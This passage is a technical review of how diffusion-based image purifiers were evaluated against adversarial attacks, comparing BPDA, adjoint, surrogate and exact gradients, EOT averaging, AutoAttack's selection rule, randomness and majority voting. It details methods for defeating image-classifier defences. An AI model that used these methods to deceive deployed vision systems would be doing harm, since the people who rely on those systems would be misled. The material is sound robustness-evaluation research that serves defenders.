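DISCO rebuilds the picture with a network that predicts the colour at each position, rather than with a diffusion model. An attack with direct gradients reduced its accuracy to 0%, whereas BPDA had left nearly half of the images correctly classified. The 0% is the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results, so the choice of attack may have contributed to the difference, but the result still refutes all earlier claims that this pipeline is robust.

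SODEF passes a classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed to pull slightly disturbed features back to a stable point. The classifier without SODEF had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When the attack used adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise this by about four points. When the attack used direct backpropagation, accuracy with SODEF fell to 49.28%, more than four points below the classifier alone, so SODEF seems to have done harm. Both figures are upper bounds, so they can't prove which system is more robust. But AutoAttack's figures for conventional robust networks have rarely fallen much under later attacks, so the bound for the plain classifier is probably close to the truth. The neural ODE model on RobustBench shows the same pattern.

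### Exact gradients for DiffPure

The surrogate's gradient is only approximate, so it was unclear how much stronger an attack with the exact gradient would be. *ADBM* uses checkpointing to compute the exact gradient. Its attack on DiffPure takes 200 PGD steps and averages each gradient over 20 runs, with 100 denoising steps per run. This requires 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 calls to the denoising network for a single image. The paper compares the result with four other evaluations.

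| Evaluation of DiffPure in *ADBM* | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method, as first published | 71.29% |
| Exact gradient, with fewer steps or runs (Chen and colleagues, 2023) | 53.52% |
| Surrogate, following Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Exact gradient, 200 steps and 20 runs | 45.83% |

The 71.29% matches the result Nie and colleagues obtained with a larger classifier, so the table may not use the same classifier throughout. Using their 70.64% for the smaller classifier instead barely changes the drop.

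The evaluation by Chen and colleagues also used checkpointing to compute exact gradients, yet its attack was slightly weaker than the surrogate. *ADBM* attributes this to too few iterations or too few runs averaged per gradient. Its own attack seems to have reached the point where more runs or steps don't help. Averaging over 40 runs instead of 20 left robust accuracy at 45.64%, and taking 400 steps instead of 200 left it at 46.16%, both within the normal variation between repetitions.

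The exact gradient's advantage over the surrogate is less certain. Attacks using the surrogate left robust accuracy at 51.13% in this comparison but at 46.84% in the original paper, one point above the exact-gradient result. These figures put the advantage between one and five points, compared with more than 20 from replacing the adjoint method.

In the original DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues also tested a version that removes the noise deterministically, without adding fresh noise at each denoising step. It had 39.86% robust accuracy under adjoint gradients, compared with 70.64% for the random version, and they concluded that the extra randomness made the defence much stronger. *ADBM* made a similar comparison with exact gradients and found 41.21% for a deterministic sampler and 45.83% for the random one, so the measured benefit of randomness fell from about 31 percentage points to about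 5. The deterministic results barely differ between the two papers, which suggests that the adjoint method worked reasonably well on the deterministic version and failed on the random one.

The same paper casts doubt on the value of a long denoising process. With the deterministic sampler, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps, 42.16% with five and 41.41% with one. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Most of the 100 steps therefore seem to have made the pipeline harder to test without making it more robust. Cutting them to five reduces the attack to 20,000 network calls per image, an amount of computation that *ADBM* describes as comparable to AutoAttack's. A designer who wants others to check a purifier should probably publish a version with few steps.

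### DiffAttack and its re-evaluation

Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack, which adds a loss on the intermediate images, lowered robust accuracy by over 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and over 10 on ImageNet compared with the best earlier attacks. Du and colleagues cite DiffAttack's published results as 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 54.69% for a purifier with discrete noising steps.

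Du and colleagues got higher figures when they ran DiffAttack and then reclassified its final images. A single run of the purifier gave 55.49% and 64.70%. Averaging the classifier's output over 50 runs gave 61.57% and 67.65%. They argue that stopping at the first random run in which an image fools the system overstates an attack's success, because some of those images won't fool it again.

They also argue that DiffAttack doesn't follow the true gradient. The criticism is fair for DiffPure, where they say the attack relies on the adjoint method, but less convincing for the discrete purifier. Kang and colleagues describe a backward calculation that applies the ordinary chain rule one step at a time, and adding a term to the loss doesn't make the gradient of that loss inexact. The dispute there is over whether the extra term is a good objective. The new attack on the discrete purifier left accuracy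 at 35.29%, far below the figure for the re-tested DiffAttack, but the two attacks differ in both loss and code, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra term weakened DiffAttack.

### The 2026 full-gradient study

Du and colleagues observed in 2026 that evaluations of purifiers still often rely on BPDA, adjoint gradients or surrogates. Their framework, MEFA, uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients. They attacked 510 fixed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, using both APGD and fixed-step PGD (step size 2/255). Each attack ran for 100 steps, with gradients averaged over 20 runs. They then classified each saved image by averaging the output over 50 fresh runs of the purifier.

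The tests covered three purifiers: DiffPure, the discrete diffusion purifier, and an energy-based model that takes 1,500 steps. Every attack in the table used the same purifiers, images and classifier.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Exact gradient, PGD | Exact gradient, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 35.29% |
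| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 6.08% |

Exact gradients lowered robust accuracy by more than 40 points in every row, while APGD and fixed-step PGD never differed by more than one point, or five images. APGD's step rule can make a difference on a single classifier, but here the quality of the gradient mattered far more. Running APGD on a purifier with BPDA gradients would overstate its robustness much more than running plain PGD with exact gradients.

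The purifier's training data also mattered. When Du and colleagues trained the discrete purifier on food photographs and used it to protect the CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy with exact gradients was 7.65%. A version trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, kept 37.89%, about the same as one trained on CIFAR-10. Under BPDA, the food and CINIC-10 versions had fairly similar scores, 36.86% and 43.33%, which largely hid how little the food-trained purifier helped.

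Exact gradients are slow to compute. On workstations with three modest graphics cards each, one experiment on DiffPure took nine days and one on the energy-based model took four and a half. For DiffPure, Du and colleagues report about 18 minutes per image with MEFA, 23 with the adjoint method and 4 with the surrogate. The adjoint method was therefore slower than MEFA as well as weaker, although they expect larger batches to speed it up slightly. The surrogate is the only approximation with a clear practical advantage.

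Their own tests of these two alternatives have problems. They report 88.33% robust accuracy under the adjoint attack, compared with 74.38% in Lee and Kim's version. They give the sample as 100 images, but 100 images run once each can't produce 88.33%, which would fit 53 correct answers out of 60. The surrogate attack left 50.39% robust accuracy on the full 510 images. Clean accuracy in that test was 80.00%, compared with 88.82% for the standard pipeline, and they attribute the drop to the surrogate's shorter denoising. That test seems to have measured the robustness of a different purifier from the original. Lee and Kim's procedure gives a fairer comparison because it tests the finished images on the full purifier.

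### When an exact gradient is not enough

The energy-based model exposes a limit of exact gradients. Such a model gives every image a number U, its energy, which is low for images that resemble the training data. Each purification step moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

v_(k+1) = v_k − (η²/2) · ∇U(v_k) + η · noise.

To pass a gradient back through this step, the attacker needs the step's Jacobian, which is

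I − (η²/2) · H(v_k).

I is the identity matrix, and H contains the second derivatives of U, which describe how the slope of the energy changes as the image changes.

The original model, published by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu in 2021, uses the leaky ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. A network built from such functions and linear layers is piecewise linear. Within each piece the slope is constant, so H is zero and the Jacobian is I. The product of 1,500 such matrices is still I, so backpropagation through the whole purifier gives the same gradient as BPDA with the identity, as Du and colleagues point out for this kind of network.

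The gradient is correct inside each piece of the purifier's function, but it doesn't include the jumps in slope at the boundaries between pieces. A perturbation large enough to move the image across a boundary can change the purifier's behaviour in a way that no derivative taken inside a piece captures.

Du and colleagues therefore trained a new model with a smooth activation function, so that H was no longer zero. This model fell from 49.80% under BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients. They also compare the 6.08% with the 54.90% that Hill and colleagues published for the original, but that comparison changes both the gradient and the network. The original still had 53.5% when they re-tested it with BPDA. The two networks behave similarly under BPDA, so the original is probably fragile too, but the 6.08% applies only to the smooth one. Transferring adversarial images from the smooth network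 to the original would test this directly. Hill, one of the original designers, is also a co-author of the new study.

Nothing similar protects the diffusion purifiers, whose networks already use smooth activation functions.

### What the corrections in DiffBreak add

Kassis and colleagues corrected the faults they had found in earlier gradient code and reran AutoAttack on diffusion purifiers. They report that AutoAttack did significantly better than previous attacks, even when they judged each final image from a single purification, as most earlier papers had. They take this as evidence that faulty gradients had made purifiers look stronger than they were.

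The comparison doesn't show which fault mattered most, because the corrections included both better code and averaging gradients over many more runs, up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

Other groups' results suggest that the coding faults may have had a limited effect on plain DiffPure's final score. The exact-gradient attack in *ADBM*, which predates the corrections, left 45.83% robust accuracy. Du and colleagues, who checked their gradients against direct backpropagation, measured 43.53% with PGD and a single purification. With about 500 images in each test, a two-point difference could easily come from the choice of images. These results don't rule out larger effects elsewhere. *ADBM* used a discrete sampler, so it may have avoided the rounding problem in the continuous solver. The corrections should matter most for guided purifiers.

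### Classifier-only and end-to-end scores

Nie and colleagues also ran a classifier-only test with AutoAttack. The table compares these results with their end-to-end results and the later results from Du and colleagues, all with a single purification per image. Without DiffPure, the classifier-only attack reduced accuracy to 0.00% in all three settings.

| Setting | Clean accuracy with DiffPure | Classifier-only | End-to-end, adjoint | End-to-end, exact |
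|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 89.02% | 89.58% | 70.64% | 43.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 91.03% | 90.37% | 78.58% | 70.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 67.79% | 67.01% | 40.93% | 24.00% |

The exact results come from different images, and the ImageNet figure is based on only 100 of them, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. In the classifier-only results, an attack that destroyed the classifier's accuracy had no measurable effect on the pipeline, which stayed within a point of its accuracy on unaltered images. In the first row, accuracy was slightly higher on the attacked images, which is possible because Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and robust accuracy on a sample.

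DiffPure clearly removes perturbations designed for the classifier alone, which has some practical value against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. But accuracy under this classifier-only attack is almost useless for predicting accuracy against an attacker who does know. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, it is about twice the accuracy under an attack that uses exact end-to-end gradients.

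The size of the gap depends on the threat model. Switching from the classifier-only attack to exact gradients lowered DiffPure's score by 46 points under the ℓ∞ limit and by about 20 under the ℓ2 limit. A tester therefore can't correct a classifier-only score by subtracting a standard amount.

The older purifier of Yoon and colleagues shows a similar gap. Its robust accuracy was 80.24% under their classifier-only attack and 33.48% under Lee and Kim's attack using direct gradients, although the two papers used different set-ups.

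### Purification against adversarial training

The new figures reverse DiffPure's original lead. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now at most about 42% to 46%, depending on the test, while the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat scored 65.24% under AutoAttack. This gap of roughly 20 points is too large to attribute to the choice of 500 images. An older adversarially trained network in the same comparison, from 2020, scored 59.96%.

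Although the re-evaluations refute DiffPure's published figure, the defence still stops some attacks, since the same attacks reduce the unprotected classifier to about 0% accuracy. The new figures are only upper bounds, but two groups with separate code got similar results, and one of them found no benefit from more steps or more averaging, so a simple oversight is less likely.

Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as a defence against unanticipated attacks. They compared it with a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which kept 19.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1 and 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the image, while DiffPure kept 70.9% and 55.0%. DiffPure's figures came from the original evaluation with adjoint gradients, so they are probably too high as well. *ADBM* reports that its purifier, a modified diffusion model, was much more robust than adversarially trained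 networks to attacks they had not been trained on. Its stronger attack was designed for evaluations of this kind, so purification's advantage on unfamiliar attacks is probably real, though smaller than DiffPure's original figures suggested.

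## Experiments on randomness in the pipeline

A diffusion purifier draws new noise every time it cleans an image, which makes the attacker's gradient uncertain during the search. The noise also makes the test result uncertain, because it depends on how many times the tester runs the pipeline and how many errors count as a failure. Researchers disagree on both choices, and on whether the randomness itself protects the system.

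### Averaging gradients over random runs

Since the attacker knows only the distribution of the noise n, expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for the image z that maximises the average loss over the noise:

average over n of L(c(g(z, n)), y), subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε.

The attacker estimates the gradient of this average by taking the mean gradient over several runs. The number of runs matters a great deal in an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose one entry has a true average of 0.2 and varies between runs according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, compared with 81% for an average over 20 runs and 99% for an average over 128.

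Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of averaging gradients over several runs in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using exact gradients and 20 steps of PGD. Averaging over ten runs instead of one lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.04% to 55.96% for DiffPure and from 53.13% to 40.97% for GDMP. On a similar purifier, accuracy kept falling as they added more runs, but by less each time. Each extra run requires another full forward and backward pass through the purifier.

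A perfect estimate of this gradient can still lead to the wrong image, because a higher average loss does not always mean a higher chance of error. Suppose that one image has a cross-entropy loss of 10 in a fifth of the runs and 0.1 in the rest, an average of about 2.1. Another has a loss of 1.5 and is misclassified in every run. EOT ranks the first image higher, even though it fools the classifier only 20% of the time and the second always fools it.

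AutoAttack's version for randomised models uses untargeted APGD twice, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the DLR loss, and averages each gradient over 20 runs of the model. It leaves out FAB, Square Attack and the targeted form of APGD.

### How a noisy loss can mislead APGD

APGD compares loss values to decide when to halve its step size and which image to keep, so averaging the gradient removes only some of the noise. The published algorithm assumes that each image has a single loss, which is true for a deterministic classifier, but in a randomised pipeline the loss for the same image varies between runs.

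Suppose that each step raises the true average loss by δ, and that single measurements vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two successive measurements then has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2 · σ. APGD halves its step size unless at least 75% of the steps seem to raise the loss. With normally distributed noise, reaching 75% requires δ to be at least about 0.95σ. If the real gains are much smaller than the noise, only about half of the steps seem to raise the loss, or around 11 of the first 22 instead of the required 17. APGD would then halve its step size even though the average loss was still rising.

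Noise also affects which image APGD stores as the "best". If 100 images all have the same average loss and APGD measures each once, the highest measurement will typically be about 2.5σ above the average. APGD keeps that image because of one lucky run. A later image with a higher average loss may not replace it, and APGD returns to it each time it halves the step size. PGD with a fixed step makes neither comparison. Averaging the loss over 20 runs as well would reduce the noise by a factor of about 4.5 and lower the gain needed per step to about 0.21σ.

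This explanation is an inference from APGD's rules, and how large the effect is in practice is uncertain. The effect was probably small in the 2026 full-gradient study by Du and colleagues, where APGD and fixed-step PGD performed almost equally.

### AutoAttack against PGD with EOT

Lee and Kim found a much larger difference. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under the random version of AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. For Yoon and colleagues' purifier, the figures were 59.53% and 33.48%. The gap widened as they added more noise before purification. They therefore recommended PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for testing diffusion purifiers.

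Kassis and colleagues later reported a far stronger result for AutoAttack, which left DiffPure at 48.05% with their corrected gradients and only ten steps. The table compares the settings of five tests on DiffPure, all at ε = 8/255 with the same classifier design.

| Test | Gradient | Steps | Runs averaged | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | Surrogate | 100 | 20 | 512 | 63.60% |
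| Lee and Kim, PGD | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues, short PGD | Exact | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, long PGD | Exact | 200 | 20 | 1,024 | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Exact, corrected | 10 | 128 | 256 | 48.05% |

The disagreement is smaller than it seems. The corrected AutoAttack is much stronger than the earlier AutoAttack but about as strong as the earlier PGD attack. The 1.2-point difference is three images in a sample of 256. Kassis and colleagues claim a slight improvement over the surrogate attack, but they list its result as 48.28%, which is the published mean of 46.84% plus one standard deviation.

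Faulty gradients cannot explain the original 17-point gap, because Lee and Kim used surrogate gradients for both attacks. The number of steps probably doesn't explain it either, because PGD with exact gradients reached 55.96% in only 20 steps.

Liu and colleagues found a more convincing cause in AutoAttack's code. The program accepts an image as adversarial as soon as the pipeline misclassifies it once. Suppose the program checks a new image after each of 100 steps, and the pipeline misclassifies each image in 10% of runs. The chance of at least one error is over 99.99%, so the program will almost certainly accept one of them. When the tester then classifies that image with new noise, the pipeline is right 90% of the time. The attack looks weak because the program accepted a poor image, regardless of the quality of the attack's gradients.

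They changed the program so that it evaluates candidate images 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. Besides DiffPure, they tested two purifiers built on a smaller diffusion model. One adds fresh noise at every denoising step, and the other denoises deterministically after the initial noise.

| Purifier | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, corrected selection | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
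| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| Smaller model, random denoising | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| Smaller model, deterministic denoising | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The uncorrected result for DiffPure is close to the 63.60% that Lee and Kim measured. After the correction, AutoAttack was as strong as PGD on DiffPure and stronger on the other two purifiers. On one purifier, it took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD.

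This history weakens part of the case for the corrected gradients in DiffBreak. Kassis and colleagues cite the drop from 62.11% to their own 48.05% as confirmation that Liu and colleagues' gradient code was faulty. But the 62.11% came from the flawed selection rule, and changing that rule alone lowered it by six points. The longer PGD attack reached 48.93% with the supposedly faulty gradients.

Kassis and colleagues report 30.86% robust accuracy for DiffPure under what they describe as the corrected AutoAttack protocol, against the earlier 56.25%. They counted an image as broken if it was misclassified in any of 20 final runs, whereas Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 runs to choose the image. An image with a 5% error rate per run has a 64% chance of being misclassified at least once in 20 runs, so the scoring may account for much of the 25-point difference.

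A tester could settle which attack is stronger by running APGD and fixed-step PGD on the same purifier and images, with exact gradients and the same total number of network calls for both. The tester would choose each final image using one set of noise and score it using another. The study by Du and colleagues came close to this test and found the two attacks equally strong. The advice to avoid AutoAttack's unmodified random version still seems sound, but there is little evidence that APGD itself is a poor choice for these pipelines.

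### How the choice of attack changes rankings

A tester who uses the wrong attack can misjudge which kind of defence is better. Lee and Kim compared purifiers with adversarially trained networks under both attacks. They included their own purifier, which cleans each image eight times, with more noise in the later rounds, and averages ten such runs. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for networks of similar size, with the most robust adversarially trained network they listed for each threat model.

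| Threat model | Defence | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial training | 63.38% | 66.01% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | DiffPure | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Eight-round purifier | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial training | 78.80% | 85.05% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | DiffPure | 81.70% | 79.45% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Eight-round purifier | 86.48% | 83.59% |

Both purifiers beat adversarial training in both threat models under AutoAttack, but lose to it under PGD. PGD is the stronger attack against the purifiers, while AutoAttack is stronger against the adversarially trained networks. Those networks are deterministic, so AutoAttack's selection rule doesn't weaken it, and its variety of attacks gives it an advantage over PGD.

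A fairer comparison takes the lower of the two figures for each defence, since both are upper bounds. Adversarial training is then clearly ahead under the ℓ∞ limit, by 63.38% to 55.82%. The purifiers stay slightly ahead under the ℓ2 limit, but their figures come from surrogate gradients. Du and colleagues later used exact gradients to reduce DiffPure's accuracy in that setting to 70.00%, well below the 78.80% for adversarial training.

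The choice of attack also affects how large an improvement appears. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on images with adversarial changes to teach the models to remove those changes. Under 20 steps of PGD, this raised DiffPure's robust accuracy by 6.2 points, from 55.96% to 62.11%. Under their corrected AutoAttack, the gain was 2.0 points, from 56.25% to 58.20%, about a third of the gain measured with PGD.

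### Revealing the noise to the attacker

The original explanation for DiffPure is that the added noise hides the attacker's changes. Liu and colleagues suspected that the noise protects the system in another way, by making the pipeline hard for the attacker to predict. They tested this by telling the attacker which random values the purifier would use in the final test. The purifier was the smaller model with random denoising, which draws noise once at the start and again at every denoising step.

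| What the attacker knows in advance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of the noise | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
| The noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

Revealing all the randomness to the attacker removed nearly two thirds of the robustness. The purifier still helped, since the classifier alone had 0.00% accuracy under attack. For the purifier with deterministic denoising, revealing the initial noise was enough to remove almost all the robustness, because that noise is its only source of randomness.

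The table helps explain why DiffPure lost only about five points when *ADBM* switched it from random to deterministic denoising. The initial noise in that test was still random and unknown to the attacker. Either source of randomness can partly hide the best direction of attack, so the drop from removing one of them underestimates the effect of both together.

Liu and colleagues also gave an attacker 128 sets of noise and computed a single step along the gradient averaged over all of them. This step raised the loss only moderately, whereas a step computed for one known set raised it sharply. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw of noise. The evidence is fairly weak, because they took only one step on 128 images, and a longer search could find an effective change in a direction other than that of the initial average gradient.

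### Fixing the random seed

A year earlier, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising itself. They reset DiffPure's random seed (the number from which a program generates its random values) before every run, so it added the same noise pattern each time. Under the APGD attack from AutoAttack, this version kept 67% accuracy, compared with 88% for the ordinary random version, and so retained 76% of the robustness. A version that alternated between two noise patterns kept 83%, and one with three patterns did as well as the fully random one.

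In both experiments, the attacker computes the change against the noise that the purifier will actually use. The experiments differ in which noise is fixed and in how strong the attack is.

Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random element, but DiffPure's standard sampler also adds noise during denoising. If resetting the seed did not fix this later noise, their experiment corresponds to the other study's test that revealed only the initial noise, in which 96% of the robustness remained.

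Their attack was also weak. DiffPure classifies about 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a robust accuracy of 88% means the attack on the random version lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. They used the published code of each defence, and DiffPure's original evaluation relied on adjoint gradients, which later tests showed to be poor. The 76% is therefore a ratio of two loose upper bounds, and it is weak evidence of how much robustness would remain under a stronger attack.

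The known-noise experiment is the better evidence because it used exact gradients and specified the noise at every stage. However, it used a smaller diffusion model than DiffPure's and only 20 attack steps. Fixing all the noise in the original DiffPure and attacking it with exact gradients would resolve the remaining doubt.

Lucas and colleagues have a stronger case on randomised smoothing. This defence adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. With about five or more copies, a version with a fixed set of noise patterns was as robust to PGD as the random version. They attribute the robustness to combining several answers. But fixing the noise removes the defence's mathematical guarantee, which depends on fresh random samples.

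Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues expect that averaging over many noise draws can smooth out the sharp changes in the loss that an attacker exploits, while a single draw leaves them in place. Together, the experiments suggest that combining many runs can protect a system even if the attacker knows the noise, whereas a single run protects it mainly while the noise stays secret.

The rules that Carlini and colleagues proposed allow a defence to rely on secret noise of this kind, but it is hard to tell whether more noise makes a system safer or only harder to attack with limited computation. Liu and colleagues added an extra random stage to DiffPure and saw robust accuracy rise from 55.96% to 59.77%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. In both cases, the attack averaged gradients over ten runs. As they point out, noisier gradients need more runs for the same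 precision, so part of the gain may have come from a less accurate attack.

A deterministic copy of a defence is also easier to check for gradient masking, because randomness would confuse the results. Lucas and colleagues propose choosing one to six directions in which to change an image and trying a grid of points along them. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same small region, the gradients are probably misleading. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On k-winners-take-all, the defence designed to destroy gradient information, PGD found 63% and the grid 95%. The grid can't cover all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but it tests for gradient masking directly.

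### Repeated attempts and majority votes

An attacker who fails against a randomised system can submit the same image again. If the chance of an error is p on each run, the chance of at least one error in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't need gradients to repeat the attempt, but does need a way to tell whether it has worked.

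A defender can also use repetition, by purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote. With the same 10% error rate per run, a vote over 11 runs is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if the attacker can push the single-run error rate above one half, voting makes an error more likely. The table gives the chance of an error for three single-run error rates.

| Error rate per run | At least one error in ten attempts | Wrong majority in 11 runs |
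|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 25% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

The same altered image can be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how the system is used. Kassis and colleagues contrast a login system, which might block a user after ten attempts, with spam and phishing filters, where an attacker can often retry without limit. For such filters, even a small error rate on a single run can be unacceptable.

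Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results to simulate votes of different sizes. The random version became less accurate as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 copies, while a version with fixed noise stayed equally accurate. They conclude that designers should avoid randomness where possible.

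That recommendation holds only if the attacker submits exactly the same image every time. A persistent attacker could get new chances against a deterministic system by slightly altering the image between attempts, and an image that fools the system once will fool it every time. Fixed noise prevents an attacker from succeeding through repetition alone, but an attacker who learns the noise can rely on it staying the same.

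### Worst-case robustness

DiffHammer, the attack designed for diffusion purifiers, introduced a score for repeated attempts called worst-case robustness, which is the share of images that the pipeline classifies correctly in every one of N runs, usually ten. The attack is based on the assumption that some random runs of a purifier are vulnerable and others are not, and that gradients from the second group steer the search in the wrong direction. In the DiffHammer paper, DiffPure's worst-case robustness was 22.66% under DiffHammer and 36.91% under PGD with gradients through the whole pipeline.

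Kassis and colleagues repeated these tests with corrected gradients and added a score based on a majority vote. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, a larger classifier than in the single-run tests, and up to 100 attack steps. Both scores below use ten runs.

| Purifier | Attack | Worst-case robustness | Majority-vote robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | AutoAttack with BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
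| DiffPure | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack, corrected | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer, corrected | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack with BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack, corrected | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer, corrected | 7.81% | 25.39% |

When the attack uses exact gradients and a single error in ten runs counts as a failure, both purifiers fail on most images. Taking a majority vote instead raises robustness by more than 20 percentage points for DiffPure and about 10 for GDMP, but both remain far less robust than a good adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, DiffPure's worst-case robustness was 12.11% with one classifier and 21.09% with another. Majority votes over eight runs raised these figures to 29.69% and 32.81%.

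Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer has no advantage over an ordinary attack with correct gradients. This is convincing for the majority vote, where DiffHammer was ahead by three images on DiffPure and behind by 22 on GDMP. They also dismiss as noise its lead of 18 images out of 256 in worst-case robustness on DiffPure, but an attack that concentrates on vulnerable runs might well do better when one error is enough for success. DiffHammer had no similar lead on GDMP, so it is hard to be sure either way.

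### When to count an error

These worst-case figures may be too pessimistic because of how often the tester checks for errors. Kassis and colleagues describe testing ten purified copies after every attack step and stopping at the first misclassified copy. Over 100 steps, that allows up to 1,000 checks per image. If each check had a constant 0.1% chance of error, the attack would be counted as successful 63% of the time, although a real attacker who submitted the image ten times would succeed about 1% of the time.

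Under BPDA, a weak attack, DiffPure's worst-case robustness was 32.81%, but a majority vote across runs still classified 72.27% of the images correctly. Many of the images counted as broken must therefore have failed in only a minority of runs.

The worst-case results also lack a matching baseline, because the 89.06% accuracy on unaltered images comes from a single run per image. Some unaltered images would also fail at least once in ten runs, so comparing 89.06% with the worst-case 17.19% exaggerates the attack's effect.

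Repeated checking can also affect votes over a small number of runs. If an image fools the pipeline in 30% of runs, a majority vote over ten runs is wrong about 5% of the time. If a new vote is taken after each of 100 steps, at least one vote will almost certainly be wrong. With 128 runs per vote, this would practically never happen. When Kassis and colleagues increased the vote from 10 runs to 128, robust accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.80% to 32.81% for GDMP, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over more runs. They say the larger vote made the defence stronger, but some of the rise may instead come from fewer lucky successes during the attack's search.

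Du and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the search from the final test. Their validation protocol scores each saved image on 50 new runs, so the noise that helped to select the image does not affect its score. For systems that allow repeated attempts, a tester could also classify each saved image repeatedly on new runs and report its error rate. Readers could then calculate the chance of success for a given number of attempts or size of vote.

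Their results also show that averaging helps much less against a strong attack. Averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy by about six points against DiffAttack, but lowered it by about two against their own exact-gradient attack. Lee and Kim likewise found that combining several runs improved accuracy on unaltered images, by about eight points with 40 runs at a high noise level, but left robust accuracy about the same. These results fit how voting works, because a strong attack leaves many images with error rates above one half, and voting makes errors on those images more likely.

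Voting also takes longer, although ten copies of a CIFAR-10 image add little delay. On one A100 graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues measured 5.3 seconds to purify one copy, 6.5 seconds for ten together and 26.5 seconds for 128. On larger ImageNet pictures, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25.

Randomness and missing gradients can together make a purifier look much more robust than it is. MimicDiffusion, which uses the input only as guidance, had a published robust accuracy of 92.67%. After Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient, its majority-vote robustness over 128 runs was 25.78%, and its worst-case robustness was 2.73%. The majority-vote figure is a better measure of the vulnerability the original test missed, because a single unlucky run doesn't count as a failure.

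Kassis and colleagues also designed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP, even with majority voting, to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet. The attack limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of the change to each pixel, so these results don't lower the upper bounds at ε = 8/255 or 4/255. They show that a majority vote which withstands some ℓ∞ attacks may offer almost no protection against other kinds of change.

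## Tests on compression, audio, video and vision-language pipelines

Some pipelines purify a photograph before classifying it. Others compress the picture first, work on sound or video, or pass an encoded picture to a language model. In all of them, the attacker looks for a small change to the first input that spoils the final output. The studies differ mainly in how well they computed the gradient for that search.

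### Learned compression before a classifier

Lossy compression discards detail that people barely notice, and may also remove some of an attacker's change. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Keep It Real* on ImageNet, using JPEG and learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress and rebuild images. Their white-box attack used fixed-step PGD, not APGD, with gradients through both the codec and the classifier. The codecs are deterministic, so the attack did not need to average over random runs.

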